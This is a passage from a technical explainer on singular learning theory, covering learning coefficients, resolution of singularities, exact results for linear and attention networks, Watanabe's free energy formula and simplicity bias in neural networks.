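where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, φ is the prior density and z is a complex number with positive real part. If the model cannot represent the truth exactly, we first subtract the smallest value of K.

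To see what this has to do with volume, group the parameter settings by their loss. If V(t) = c·t^λ for t between 0 and 1, the volume of settings with loss between t and t + dt is cλ·t^(λ−1)·dt. The integral becomes

ζ(z) = cλ ∫₀¹ t^(z+λ−1) dt = cλ / (z + λ).

This formula also makes sense for negative z, but it has a pole at z = −λ, meaning that it becomes infinite there. A logarithm in V(t) raises the power of (z + λ) in the denominator, and this power is called the order of the pole. In general, all the poles of ζ are negative rational numbers. The one nearest zero is −λ, and its order is m.

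The two losses with a product form are easy to check. On the square, K = a²b² gives ζ(z) = [2/(2z + 1)]², which has a pole of order two at −1/2, matching λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, ζ(z) = [2/(2z + 1)][2/(4z + 1)], which has poles at −1/2 and −1/4. The pole nearest zero, −1/4, has order one, which agrees with the area.

The learning coefficient λ can also be defined without complex numbers. Aoyagi (2025) proves in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* that, as the exponent s increases, the integral of 1/K^s near the minimum stops being finite at s = λ. Algebraic geometers call this threshold the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and many papers on neural networks use that name for the learning coefficient.

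### Resolution of singularities

The integrals for a²b² and w₁²w₂⁴ were easy because each loss is a product of powers of single coordinates, so the integral splits into one factor per coordinate. Most losses don't have this form. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can always produce it, provided that the loss is analytic. This is resolution of singularities, and the calculation of λ then has four steps:

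1. Near the minima, replace w by new coordinates u through a map w = g(u). This usually takes several overlapping patches.
2. In each patch, write the loss as u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the factor by which g changes volumes as u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) times something that is never zero. The exponents k and h are non-negative integers.
3. For each coordinate with k_j above zero, compute (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The integral over that coordinate has a pole at minus this number.
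4. Take the smallest of these numbers over all coordinates and patches. This is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach it.

Since the exponents are integers, λ has to be rational.

The loss w₁² + w₂² is a sum rather than a product, so it needs this treatment. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²), and the map changes volumes by a factor |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. This leaves k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the value from the area of the disc. Here u₂ is the slope of a line through the origin, so the change of variables replaces the origin with a line of points, one for each slope. A second patch with the roles of w₁ and w₂ exchanged covers the steep lines and gives the same value.

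Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one is notoriously difficult. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that computes the local coefficient exactly for every polynomial loss in two parameters. The algorithm uses the Newton polygon. Each term w₁^i·w₂^j in the loss contributes the point (i, j) and everything above and to the right of it, and the polygon is the convex hull of all these points. If the diagonal enters the polygon at (s, s) and the coordinates are suitable, then λ = 1/s. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), which gives 1/4, and for w₁² + w₂² it enters at (1, 1), which gives 1.

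This method can give the wrong λ if the condition on coordinates is not met. For the loss (w₁ − w₂)², the diagonal also enters at (1, 1), but the true λ is 1/2 because only the difference between the two parameters affects the loss. Using w₁ − w₂ as a coordinate moves the entry point to (2, 2), which gives the correct value. The algorithm finds such a coordinate change in a bounded number of steps. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to polynomial networks that repeat the same two weights in every layer, and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

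### One solution at a time

The volume law applies to the whole parameter space as well as to a small ball. Watanabe's original learning coefficient is global, so V(ε) is the volume of all parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the version for one solution w*. The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the global minima, because the smallest exponent dominates the volume as ε shrinks.

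The LLC can differ even between settings that compute the same function. For w₁²w₂⁴, it is 1/4 everywhere on the horizontal axis, but 1/2 everywhere on the vertical axis except the origin. Muta and Imaizumi define the LLC as the limit when the ball around w* shrinks to a point, so a more degenerate solution some distance away does not affect it.

The prior has almost no influence on the learning coefficient. If the prior's density near w* stays between two positive constants, it changes V(ε) by at most a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent.

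Lau and colleagues use the same argument to show that the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we replace the parameters with new ones through a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Near w*, this map stretches volumes by a factor between two positive constants. At every ε, the new volume therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so λ and m stay the same. V(ε) does change, so the invariance holds only in the limit of small ε.

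Unlike the learning coefficient λ, curvature can change when the parameters are rescaled in a way that leaves the function unchanged. In the model a·b·x, the settings (a, b) = (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05) both compute ½x, and a rescaling turns one into the other. The sum of the second derivatives of the loss is proportional to a² + b², which is 1.25 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. By this measure the second solution is 80 times as sharp as the first, although both have λ = 1/2.

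The inverse has to be smooth too. If K = w² and we set w = v³, v can still produce every value of w, but the loss becomes v⁶ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. This happens because the inverse map, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. So λ describes how a particular architecture implements a function, and a different parametrisation of the same functions can give a different value.

### Products of two matrices

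The simplest networks with known coefficients are linear. A network without nonlinearities or biases multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it computes a linear map, but its parameters are still degenerate. Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, written with Watanabe, determined λ and m for a product of two matrices. For two n×n matrices whose true product has rank r, the formula reduces to

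λ = n²/2 − (n − r)²/8, with m = 1, if n − r is even,

and if n − r is odd, we add 1/8 to λ and m is 2.

Two 2×2 matrices have eight parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 4. The table compares the exact values of λ with half the rank of the Hessian at the most degenerate solutions.

| Rank of the true product | Half the Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
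| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Aoyagi's later formula for deep linear networks gives the same three values, as does a symmetry-based calculation in *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026).

At rank 2 both matrices are invertible, and the symmetry between consecutive linear layers gives four flat directions. The loss is quadratic in the other four, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

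At rank 1, Varadarajan and colleagues find coordinates in which the loss is quadratic in three directions and does not depend on three others, which come from the same symmetry. The loss depends on the remaining two coordinates, v and s, only through (vs)², as in the a·b·x model at the zero function, so they contribute λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The three quadratic directions add 3/2 to λ, giving a total of λ = 2 with m = 2.

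At rank 0, the product must be zero. The largest family of solutions consists of pairs of rank-one matrices in which the second matrix maps every output of the first to zero. Choosing one matrix takes three numbers and choosing the other takes two more, so the family has dimension 5 and codimension 3, and half the codimension is 1.5.

The zero map's volume relative to that of a full-rank map therefore grows by a factor of ten, ignoring constants, each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100. For a rank-1 map, the relative volume grows only logarithmically as the tolerance falls.

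### Deeper linear networks

Aoyagi has since solved linear networks with any number of layers and any widths. The general formula depends on which layers are narrowest, but it simplifies when all widths are equal. Take N matrices of size n×n whose true product has rank r, let q = n − r, and let a be the remainder when we divide q by N. Then

λ = r(2n − r)/2 + [q²(N + 1) + a(N − a)] / (4N), and m = a(N − a) + 1.

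The first term is half the number of parameters needed to specify a matrix of rank r. The second comes from keeping the remaining q×q block of the product at zero. The table applies the formula to 10×10 matrices.

| Matrices | Parameters | λ at rank 0 | λ at rank 5 | λ at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 50 |
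| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

Every network in the table can compute the same functions, all 10×10 linear maps. With one matrix, the model is regular and every map has the same λ. With ten matrices, the zero map has a λ 22.5 lower than a full-rank map, so each halving of the tolerance multiplies its volume relative to the full-rank map's by about six million. Depth alone therefore gives low-rank maps more of the parameter space. This is the clearest exact support so far for the claim that simple functions have more implementations, although "simple" here means only low rank.

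Adding matrices also adds parameters but never raises λ, which stops falling once there are at least q matrices. Lau and colleagues generated many random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths from 100 to 2,000, and Aoyagi's formula gave lower coefficients for the deeper ones. Biases add only half the number of outputs to λ.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that in deep linear networks λ is always half the codimension of the set of solutions, and they therefore call these networks "mildly singular". They also prove that when the target is the zero map, reordering the layer widths does not change this codimension, although it can change the number of parameters. For losses like w₁²w₂⁴, λ is below half the codimension, so degeneracy can be more severe than it is in deep linear networks.

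The formula gives the global coefficient. Lau and colleagues expect the local values to differ little between the global minima of a linear network, but they note that nobody knows this for certain.

### Attention

The query and key matrices of an attention head also affect its output only through their product. Varadarajan and colleagues use this to find exact learning coefficients for a graph attention model in which these two matrices are the only trainable parameters. The target comes from a "teacher" model of the same form whose product has rank r. They assume that every small change in the product changes the attention probabilities. Whether this holds depends on the inputs and needs checking in each case.

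Take an embedding of 512 dimensions and a head of 64. The two matrices have 65,536 parameters, half of which is 32,768. The formula gives these values:

| Rank of the teacher's product | λ |
|---|---|
| 64 | 30,720 |
| 8 | 17,784 |
| 0 | 15,872 |

Subtracting the head's 4,096 symmetry directions from its parameter count and halving the result gives 30,720. This is the correct learning coefficient when the teacher has rank 64, but nearly twice the true value when it has rank 0. When the teacher has lower rank, some of the symmetries do not move the solution, so they do not add separate flat directions. Other directions have zero curvature but are not flat, and they enter the loss through products such as v·s.

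Finite symmetries, such as the permutations of hidden units, only multiply the volume by a constant, so they leave λ unchanged.

The exact values at lower ranks hold at solutions where the unused columns of both matrices are zero, and at their images under the symmetry. In some other solutions, the unused columns are nonzero and cancel in the product. Varadarajan and colleagues do not compute the local coefficient at these solutions.

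### Networks with nonlinear units

Most results for nonlinear networks are for a single hidden layer. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on λ for such networks without biases (the three layers are the input, the hidden units and the output). The bound applies to a broad class of analytic nonlinearities, including tanh and swish, a smooth relative of ReLU.

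Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. Take a network with one input, one output and H tanh units, and let the target be the zero function, so that every unit is redundant. The budget is H, the number of incoming weights. The shop sells one item for each nonzero term in the Taylor series of tanh, priced at the order of the term, so the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. We buy the cheapest items first, up to a limit of H items, and can buy a fraction of an item. The number we buy is an upper bound on 2λ.

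Four units cover the items that need 1 and 3 units, so λ is at most 1. Nine units cover three items, so λ is at most 1.5. With 100 units, we can cover ten items, so λ is at most 5 in a network with 200 parameters. For networks with a single input, Kurumadani's bound matches the exact values already known, so these figures are the true coefficients.

The network's output is a power series in x. Its coefficient of order k is proportional to the sum of a·b^k over the units, where b is a unit's incoming weight and a is its outgoing weight. A low loss requires all these sums to be small. If the incoming weights are small, the sums with high powers of b are tiny whatever the outgoing weights are, so only the first few conditions significantly reduce the volume of low-loss parameters.

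With two or more inputs, the bound can be higher than the exact learning coefficient. For example, it gives 2 for two 2×2 matrices whose product is zero, but the exact value is 1.5. For polynomial nonlinearities, Kurumadani's result applies only when the true function needs no hidden units.

Graziani's results cover polynomial networks of any depth, for target functions that no degenerate version of the architecture can compute. Here d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the architecture's continuous symmetry group. If the derivative of the parameter-function map has rank d at every real parameter setting that computes the target, then λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the rank is only ρ < d at some such setting inside the allowed region, then λ is at most (d + ρ)/4, which is below d/2.

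The functions that a polynomial network can compute form a curved surface, which may cross itself or have sharp points. Sharp points that come from a drop in rank lower the learning coefficient λ. Graziani shows that a self-crossing alone does not lower λ, because each parameter setting lies over one of the crossing sheets and the loss around it looks ordinary. Graziani works out one self-crossing completely, with d = 8 and λ = 4. For another family of singular functions, only the bound λ ≤ d/2 is known, because nobody has found all the real parameter settings that compute them.

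ReLU networks need a different approach because ReLU has a corner at zero and so is not analytic. Aoyagi divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed set of active units, so the network is linear on each region, and removes any unit that is inactive on every input. This gives learning coefficients for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the result extends to softmax outputs.

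No exact formula covers general deep nonlinear networks, including whole transformers and the convolutional networks used on images. The exact values for small models also assume that the network can represent the true function. The theory can replace this assumption with a weaker technical condition, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data. For large trained networks, researchers therefore estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near the solution, and test the estimator against the exact values for linear networks.

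## Why does Bayesian learning favour degenerate solutions?

A solution with a low learning coefficient has a large low-loss region around it. When two regions fit the data equally well, the posterior assigns more probability to the larger one. Statisticians first worked out the size of this effect for regular models, and Watanabe then found the formula for singular models.

### The Occam factor

Suppose a model has one parameter, with a uniform prior over a range of width 10. After some data arrive, only values in a range of width 0.1 still fit well. The probability that the model and its prior assign to the data is then roughly the probability at the best-fitting value times 0.1/10 = 1/100. This ratio, the share of the prior volume that still fits, is called the Occam factor. With ten such parameters it would be 10⁻²⁰.

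A more flexible model usually fits the data better at its best parameters but has a smaller Occam factor. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, pointed out that comparing models by the probability they assign to the data therefore applies Occam's razor without a separate penalty for complexity. In a comment quoted in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay described the step from prior to posterior as "an enormous collapse in accessible state-space volume". Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, derived the same razor with a low-temperature expansion, a technique from physics.

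### The Bayesian information criterion

The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability of the data:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of examples, φ is the prior density and L_n(w) is the training loss, measured as the average negative log-probability of the examples. All logarithms here are natural. In a regular model with d parameters, we can approximate the integral in three steps:

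1. Near the best-fitting setting ŵ, replace the loss by a quadratic bowl, L_n(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is the Hessian.
2. The integrand is now a bell curve, and the integral equals exp(−n·L_n(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H).
3. Take minus the logarithm, which gives F ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n plus terms that do not grow with n.

The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. The penalty (d/2) log n comes from the Occam factor. The range of values that fit the data well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter, so the volume of parameter space that fits well shrinks as n^(−d/2).

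*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an online introduction to singular learning theory, uses the BIC to compare polynomials fitted to noisy data from a quadratic curve. The quadratic has the lowest BIC, at 62.80, compared with 63.09 for a straight line and 64.83 for a cubic. A polynomial of degree 15 has the lowest training loss, but its BIC is 87.22.

The second step fails for singular models because their Hessian has zero eigenvalues at the optimum, so det H is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bell curve is the wrong shape for these models. Along an exactly flat direction the integrand doesn't narrow at all as n grows, and where the loss rises as w⁴ the integral shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Murfet and colleagues note that the BIC would almost never select a deep network, because d is so large. They call this argument against deep networks a serious mathematical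 error, since the approximation behind the BIC applies only to regular models.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The correct formula for singular models appears as a theorem in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*:

F = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where w₀ is an optimal parameter setting, λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and O(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the BIC.

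We can see why λ replaces d/2 by using the volume law. Suppose for the moment that the training loss equals the population loss. A parameter setting whose loss is ε above the minimum then has a weight proportional to exp(−nε). This weight is close to one when ε is well below 1/n and close to zero when ε is well above it. The integral is therefore about the volume of the low-loss region at tolerance 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives

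V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c. Doing the integral exactly changes only the constant.

The training loss also contains sampling noise. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that if a parameter setting's population loss is K above the minimum, its total training loss over n examples is nK above the minimum, plus noise of order √(nK). The settings that matter have K of about 1/n, so the excess loss and the noise are both about one, and the noise affects only the O(1) term. At an exact optimum, the standardised noise is 0/0, which is undefined. Resolution of singularities gives coordinates in which the standardised noise has a definite value, so resolution is necessary for handling the noise as well as the volume.

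The table shows how far the two penalties can differ in the deep linear networks from the previous section, for 10×10 matrices and n = 10,000.

| Network | Parameters | BIC penalty | λ log n, full-rank target | λ log n, zero target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 100 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| Ten matrices | 1,000 | 4,605 | 461 | 253 |

The deeper network's 900 extra parameters add nothing to the actual penalty when the target has full rank, and they lower it by 208 when the target is the zero map. The BIC, however, penalises the network for all 900.

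### Posterior odds between two regions

The same formula applies to separate regions within one network. Let regions A and B have lowest losses L_A and L_B and local learning coefficients λ_A and λ_B, both with multiplicity one. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), with the integral in F taken over that region only. The log odds are therefore

log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + constant.

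If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the more degenerate region grow as n^(λ_B − λ_A). If the losses differ, the loss term grows faster than the degeneracy term, so with enough data the region with the lower loss is more probable.

For example, the loss might rise as u² around one minimum and as u⁴ around the other, where u is the distance from the minimum. The learning coefficients are then 1/2 and 1/4. If the minima are equally deep, the odds in favour of the flatter one are about n^(1/4), or 10 to 1 at n = 10,000. If the flatter minimum is 0.01 higher, it is still slightly favoured at n = 50, but the two are about equally likely near n = 120, and the odds are about 30 to 1 against the flatter one at n = 500.

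Degeneracy therefore affects the choice only between solutions with similar losses. A coefficient λ that is lower by 10 can make up for a loss that is higher by 10·(log n)/n, which is about 0.009 at n = 10,000. Levine describes this as a preference for simplicity, where "simpler" means a smaller λ. This preference does not establish whether such solutions also compute simple functions.

### The toy model of superposition

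Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the prediction on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W is a 2×6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. Each input has a single nonzero entry, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We can picture the columns of W as six arrows in a plane, one for each input entry. In the solution called the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth entry.

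| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Because the solutions are minimally singular, each coefficient is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. At the 6-gon, rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the output, so 17 of the 18 directions affect the loss and λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 14/2.

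The log odds for the 6-gon over the 5-gon are 0.02055·n − 1.5·log n, if we ignore constants. They are negative for moderate n and reach zero near n = 445, after which the 6-gon is favoured. Chen and colleagues also estimate the constant. Their prior is bell-shaped and centred on zero, so the 6-gon has a lower prior density because its weights are larger. This subtracts 2.75 from the log odds and moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

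To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each dataset size n and classified each draw by the shape its arrows formed. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. The prediction with the constant fits this well, but the one without it is at least a quarter too low.

The paper's stated probability model has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the listed losses leave it out. With the factor included, the predicted switch would be near n = 1,300, so the agreement depends on the sampling having used the loss without the factor.

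Chen and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygon solutions and dropped suddenly between them. At each drop, the estimated local learning coefficient rose. This resembles how the posterior changes as n grows, although here the sample size was fixed and only training time increased. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents trained by reward, in which regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) falls sharply as the estimated coefficient rises sharply.

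At n = 1,000, Chen and colleagues' formula, constant included, gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon over the 5-gon, but they never saw training move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that this move may be unlikely at each training step, and that in general a high barrier can separate two regions. So the posterior can strongly favour a solution that gradient descent does not reach.

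The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis describes a weaker connection between training and the posterior: whenever training jumps between two regions, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size n. Calculations support this for most of the observed jumps. For two of them the evidence was inconclusive, because the switch would occur at a small n, where the result is very sensitive to the constants. Evidence from larger networks is needed to determine whether gradient descent behaves like a posterior more generally.

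### From free energy to generalisation

Bayesian prediction averages p(x | w) over the posterior. This average gives the next example a probability equal to the probability of all n + 1 examples divided by the probability of the first n. The loss on the next example is minus the logarithm of this ratio, which is the free energy F for n + 1 examples minus F for the first n. The expected loss on new data is therefore the expected increase in free energy from one more example.

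Adding an example raises the first term of the formula by L₀ on average, where L₀ is the lowest population loss the model can reach. It raises λ log n by λ log(1 + 1/n), which is close to λ/n. The multiplicity contributes a smaller correction, so

expected loss ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

This subtraction doesn't prove the result, because the remainder in the free energy formula could in principle change by more than 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe proves the result separately. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) also reports simulations for four models whose exact λ is known. The predicted excess losses were 0.0270, 0.0300, 0.0320 and 0.0340, and the measured averages were 3% to 5% higher.

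In a regular model with d parameters and n examples, the excess is d/(2n), which is 0.05 for 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples. The linear network with ten matrices also has 1,000 parameters, but its excess is only 0.00275 when the target is the zero map.

The region with the highest posterior probability does not always predict best. Watanabe warns that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error, and the two polygons illustrate this. If we apply the formula to each region separately, the expected loss is 0.06874 + 7/n for the 5-gon and 0.04819 + 8.5/n for the 6-gon, and these are equal at n = 73. Between n = 73 and n = 445, the posterior favours the 5-gon (again ignoring constants) even though the 6-gon should predict better.

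This is because free energy adds up the prediction losses on all the examples so far. The 6-gon predicts worse on the first few dozen examples, and its lower loss afterwards takes several hundred to make up the difference. The formula is probably inaccurate at a sample size of 73, but the gap between the two crossing points is large. So the posterior can favour degenerate solutions more strongly than is best for prediction.

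### Using a single parameter setting

A trained network is one parameter setting rather than an average over a posterior. The closest Bayesian equivalent is a single random draw from the posterior, which statisticians call Gibbs estimation. Watanabe shows that its expected loss is

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν is the singular fluctuation. To define ν, take each training example and compute the variance of log p(x | w) as w varies over the posterior. Add these variances over all n examples. The expected total approaches 2ν as n grows.

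Averaging probabilities over the posterior gives a lower loss than single parameter settings give on average. When the posterior is narrow, the difference is about half the variance of log p(x | w). On a new example, this difference is ν/n.

In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the average. In singular models, λ and ν usually differ. ν determines the gap between expected training loss and expected test loss, which is 2ν/n for both the average and the single draw. But *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) points out that ν does not appear in the free energy formula. A region can therefore be probable because of its low λ, while individual parameter settings in it generalise less well than λ alone suggests.

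Maximum likelihood, which chooses the best-fitting parameter setting, has an excess loss of C/n. In regular models C and λ both equal d/2, but Murfet and colleagues note that in singular models C is generally larger than λ. Its value depends on the largest noise fluctuation over all the optimal settings. When the set of optimal settings is large, noise is more likely to make one of them fit misleadingly well, so degeneracy that helps Bayesian averaging can increase the excess loss of maximum likelihood.

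### What the formulas assume

The theorems assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that new data come from the same distribution. They therefore don't cover dependent examples, such as a time series treated as separate points, or predictions about a changed environment.

The parameters must lie in a bounded, closed set, and the prior must not vanish too quickly near the optimum. Watanabe gives the example of a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) near an optimum at the origin, for which the errors may not fall as 1/n. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice because it doesn't depend on the coordinates, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2 in singular models. Degenerate solutions therefore have an advantage only if the prior gives them some density, as the usual bell-shaped priors do.

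The log-probability must be an analytic function of the parameters. Taken literally, this condition excludes ReLU networks, but according to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), researchers commonly accept a function made of analytic pieces. The boundary between two pieces can still fall exactly at a solution. Chen and colleagues found that their loss is not analytic at the 4-gons, where many of their training runs began.

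The formulas describe the limit of large n for a fixed model, and nobody has a general rule for how large n must be. When n is small compared with the size of the network, the constants can matter as much as λ, and the low-loss region at tolerance 1/n may be too wide for the volume law to hold.

The most technical assumption is called relatively finite variance. Let f be the log-probability of an example under the optimal distribution minus its log-probability under w. Near the optimum, the average of f² must be at most a constant times the average of f. This keeps the noise in the training loss small wherever the excess loss is small. The condition holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but Watanabe notes that it generally fails otherwise. Neural networks trained on real data are likely to be neither regular nor able to represent the true distribution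 exactly.

The preference for degenerate solutions can fail when two different distributions approximate the truth equally well, a case studied in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020). Their average losses are equal, but their total losses on any particular dataset differ by a random amount of order √n, whereas the effect of a difference in λ is of order log n. At n = 10,000, √n is 100 and log n is about 9, so chance differences in the data can outweigh a difference in λ and determine which solution the posterior favours.

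The formulas require the exact posterior, and even a close substitute can change the result. For example, variational Bayes replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution in which groups of parameters are independent. Watanabe reports that this changes the coefficient of log n in singular models.

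## Do simple functions have more implementations?

Bayesian learning favours solutions with large low-loss regions, whatever functions they compute. To test whether simple functions have the most parameter volume, researchers draw a network's parameters at random from a prior φ and record which functions appear. The probability that a random draw computes the function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] φ(w) dw,

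where the bracket equals 1 if w computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the parameter volume of f. Most of the experiments concern classification, where a function is the list of labels that the network gives to a fixed set of inputs. A small change in the parameters usually leaves every label the same, so these functions have positive volume without any loss tolerance.

### The argument from free bits

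Computer programs illustrate why we might expect simple functions to have more implementations. Suppose a machine reads a string of T bits from the left and stops once it has a complete program. If the shortest program for f has K bits, the remaining T − K bits can take any values, so at least 2^(T−K) of the 2^T strings compute f, a share of at least 2^(−K).

If T is 100, a function that needs 20 bits has at least 2^80 implementations. For a function that needs 50 bits, the same count gives 2^50, about a billion times fewer. The free bits, like the incoming weight and bias of an unused tanh unit, can change without affecting the function.

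Longer programs for f add only a little to its share. Levin's coding theorem states that for a universal machine, one that can run any program, the total share is at most a constant times 2^(−K). Simple outputs are therefore more probable than complex ones.

A feedforward network performs a fixed number of steps, so it is not a universal machine, and a function with a short program may need many carefully set weights. The lower bound of 2^(−K) therefore does not carry over to networks, although a version of the upper bound does under some conditions.

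### The simplicity-bias bound

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound for any computable map from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a neural network, the "inputs" of this map are the parameter settings and the "outputs" are the functions. The argument has three steps:

1. Given a description of the map, a short program can run through all the parameter settings and work out P(f) for every function.
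2. The program can then assign each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard code uses about −log₂ P(f) bits.
3. The codeword and the description of the map together specify f. So K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus the length of that description and a constant.

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + C), where C depends on the map but not on f. In place of the exact K(f), Dingle and colleagues use a measure based on compression, and they allow for the mismatch with two constants:

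P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

From here on, K(f) means the measured stand-in unless the text says otherwise. The slope a is roughly log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest value of K, and the default guess for b is zero. The step from the exact inequality to this formula is a conjecture about real maps, not a theorem. It comes with five conditions:

- The map is simple, so its description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
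- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, like the digits of π, which have a short description but look complex to a compression program.

The bound worked well for several maps unrelated to neural networks, including one from RNA sequences to folded shapes and one from the parameters of a circadian-rhythm model to its output curve. For RNA sequences of length 55, half of all sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes.

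One of the examples shows why the map has to be simple to favour simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a fixed 32×32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and recorded whether each entry of the result was negative. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. The random matrix takes a long description, and its details determine which outputs are common. When they used a matrix with a simple repeating pattern instead, simple outputs were more probable.

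A neural network's parameter-function map seems simple enough. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* points out that a short procedure describes it. The procedure reads the parameters, puts them into the architecture, and evaluates the network on every input. This description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, whereas a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits to write down. The condition about pseudorandom outputs is harder to check in advance.

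### What an upper bound leaves open

Under the bound, complex functions must be improbable, but simple functions can be improbable too. One example is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. A very short program computes it, but a single threshold unit applied to the input bits cannot. For that model P(parity) is zero, and the bound holds trivially. The bound also does not show that a map is biased, since an architecture could spread its parameter volume evenly over all functions.

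In the maps that Dingle and colleagues studied, many simple outputs have probabilities far below the bound. A follow-up paper, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, shows that the inputs that produce these outputs are unusually simple. Most inputs are complex, so the combined probability of these outputs is limited, and the bound is still fairly tight for most random draws.

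From this we can say what a randomly drawn network is likely to compute, but we cannot guarantee that a network can easily learn a particular simple function, because that function may be one of those far below the bound. We have to measure whether an architecture gives a reasonable volume to the functions people care about.

### The first test on networks

Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the first such measurement on a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one Boolean output. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, which are its outputs for the 128 possible inputs in numerical order. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

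Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion parameter settings and found that some functions appeared very often. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities fitted Zipf's law,

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r · 128 ln 2),

which has no adjustable parameters. Under this law the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can measure only the first ten or so, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had very little effect on the curve.

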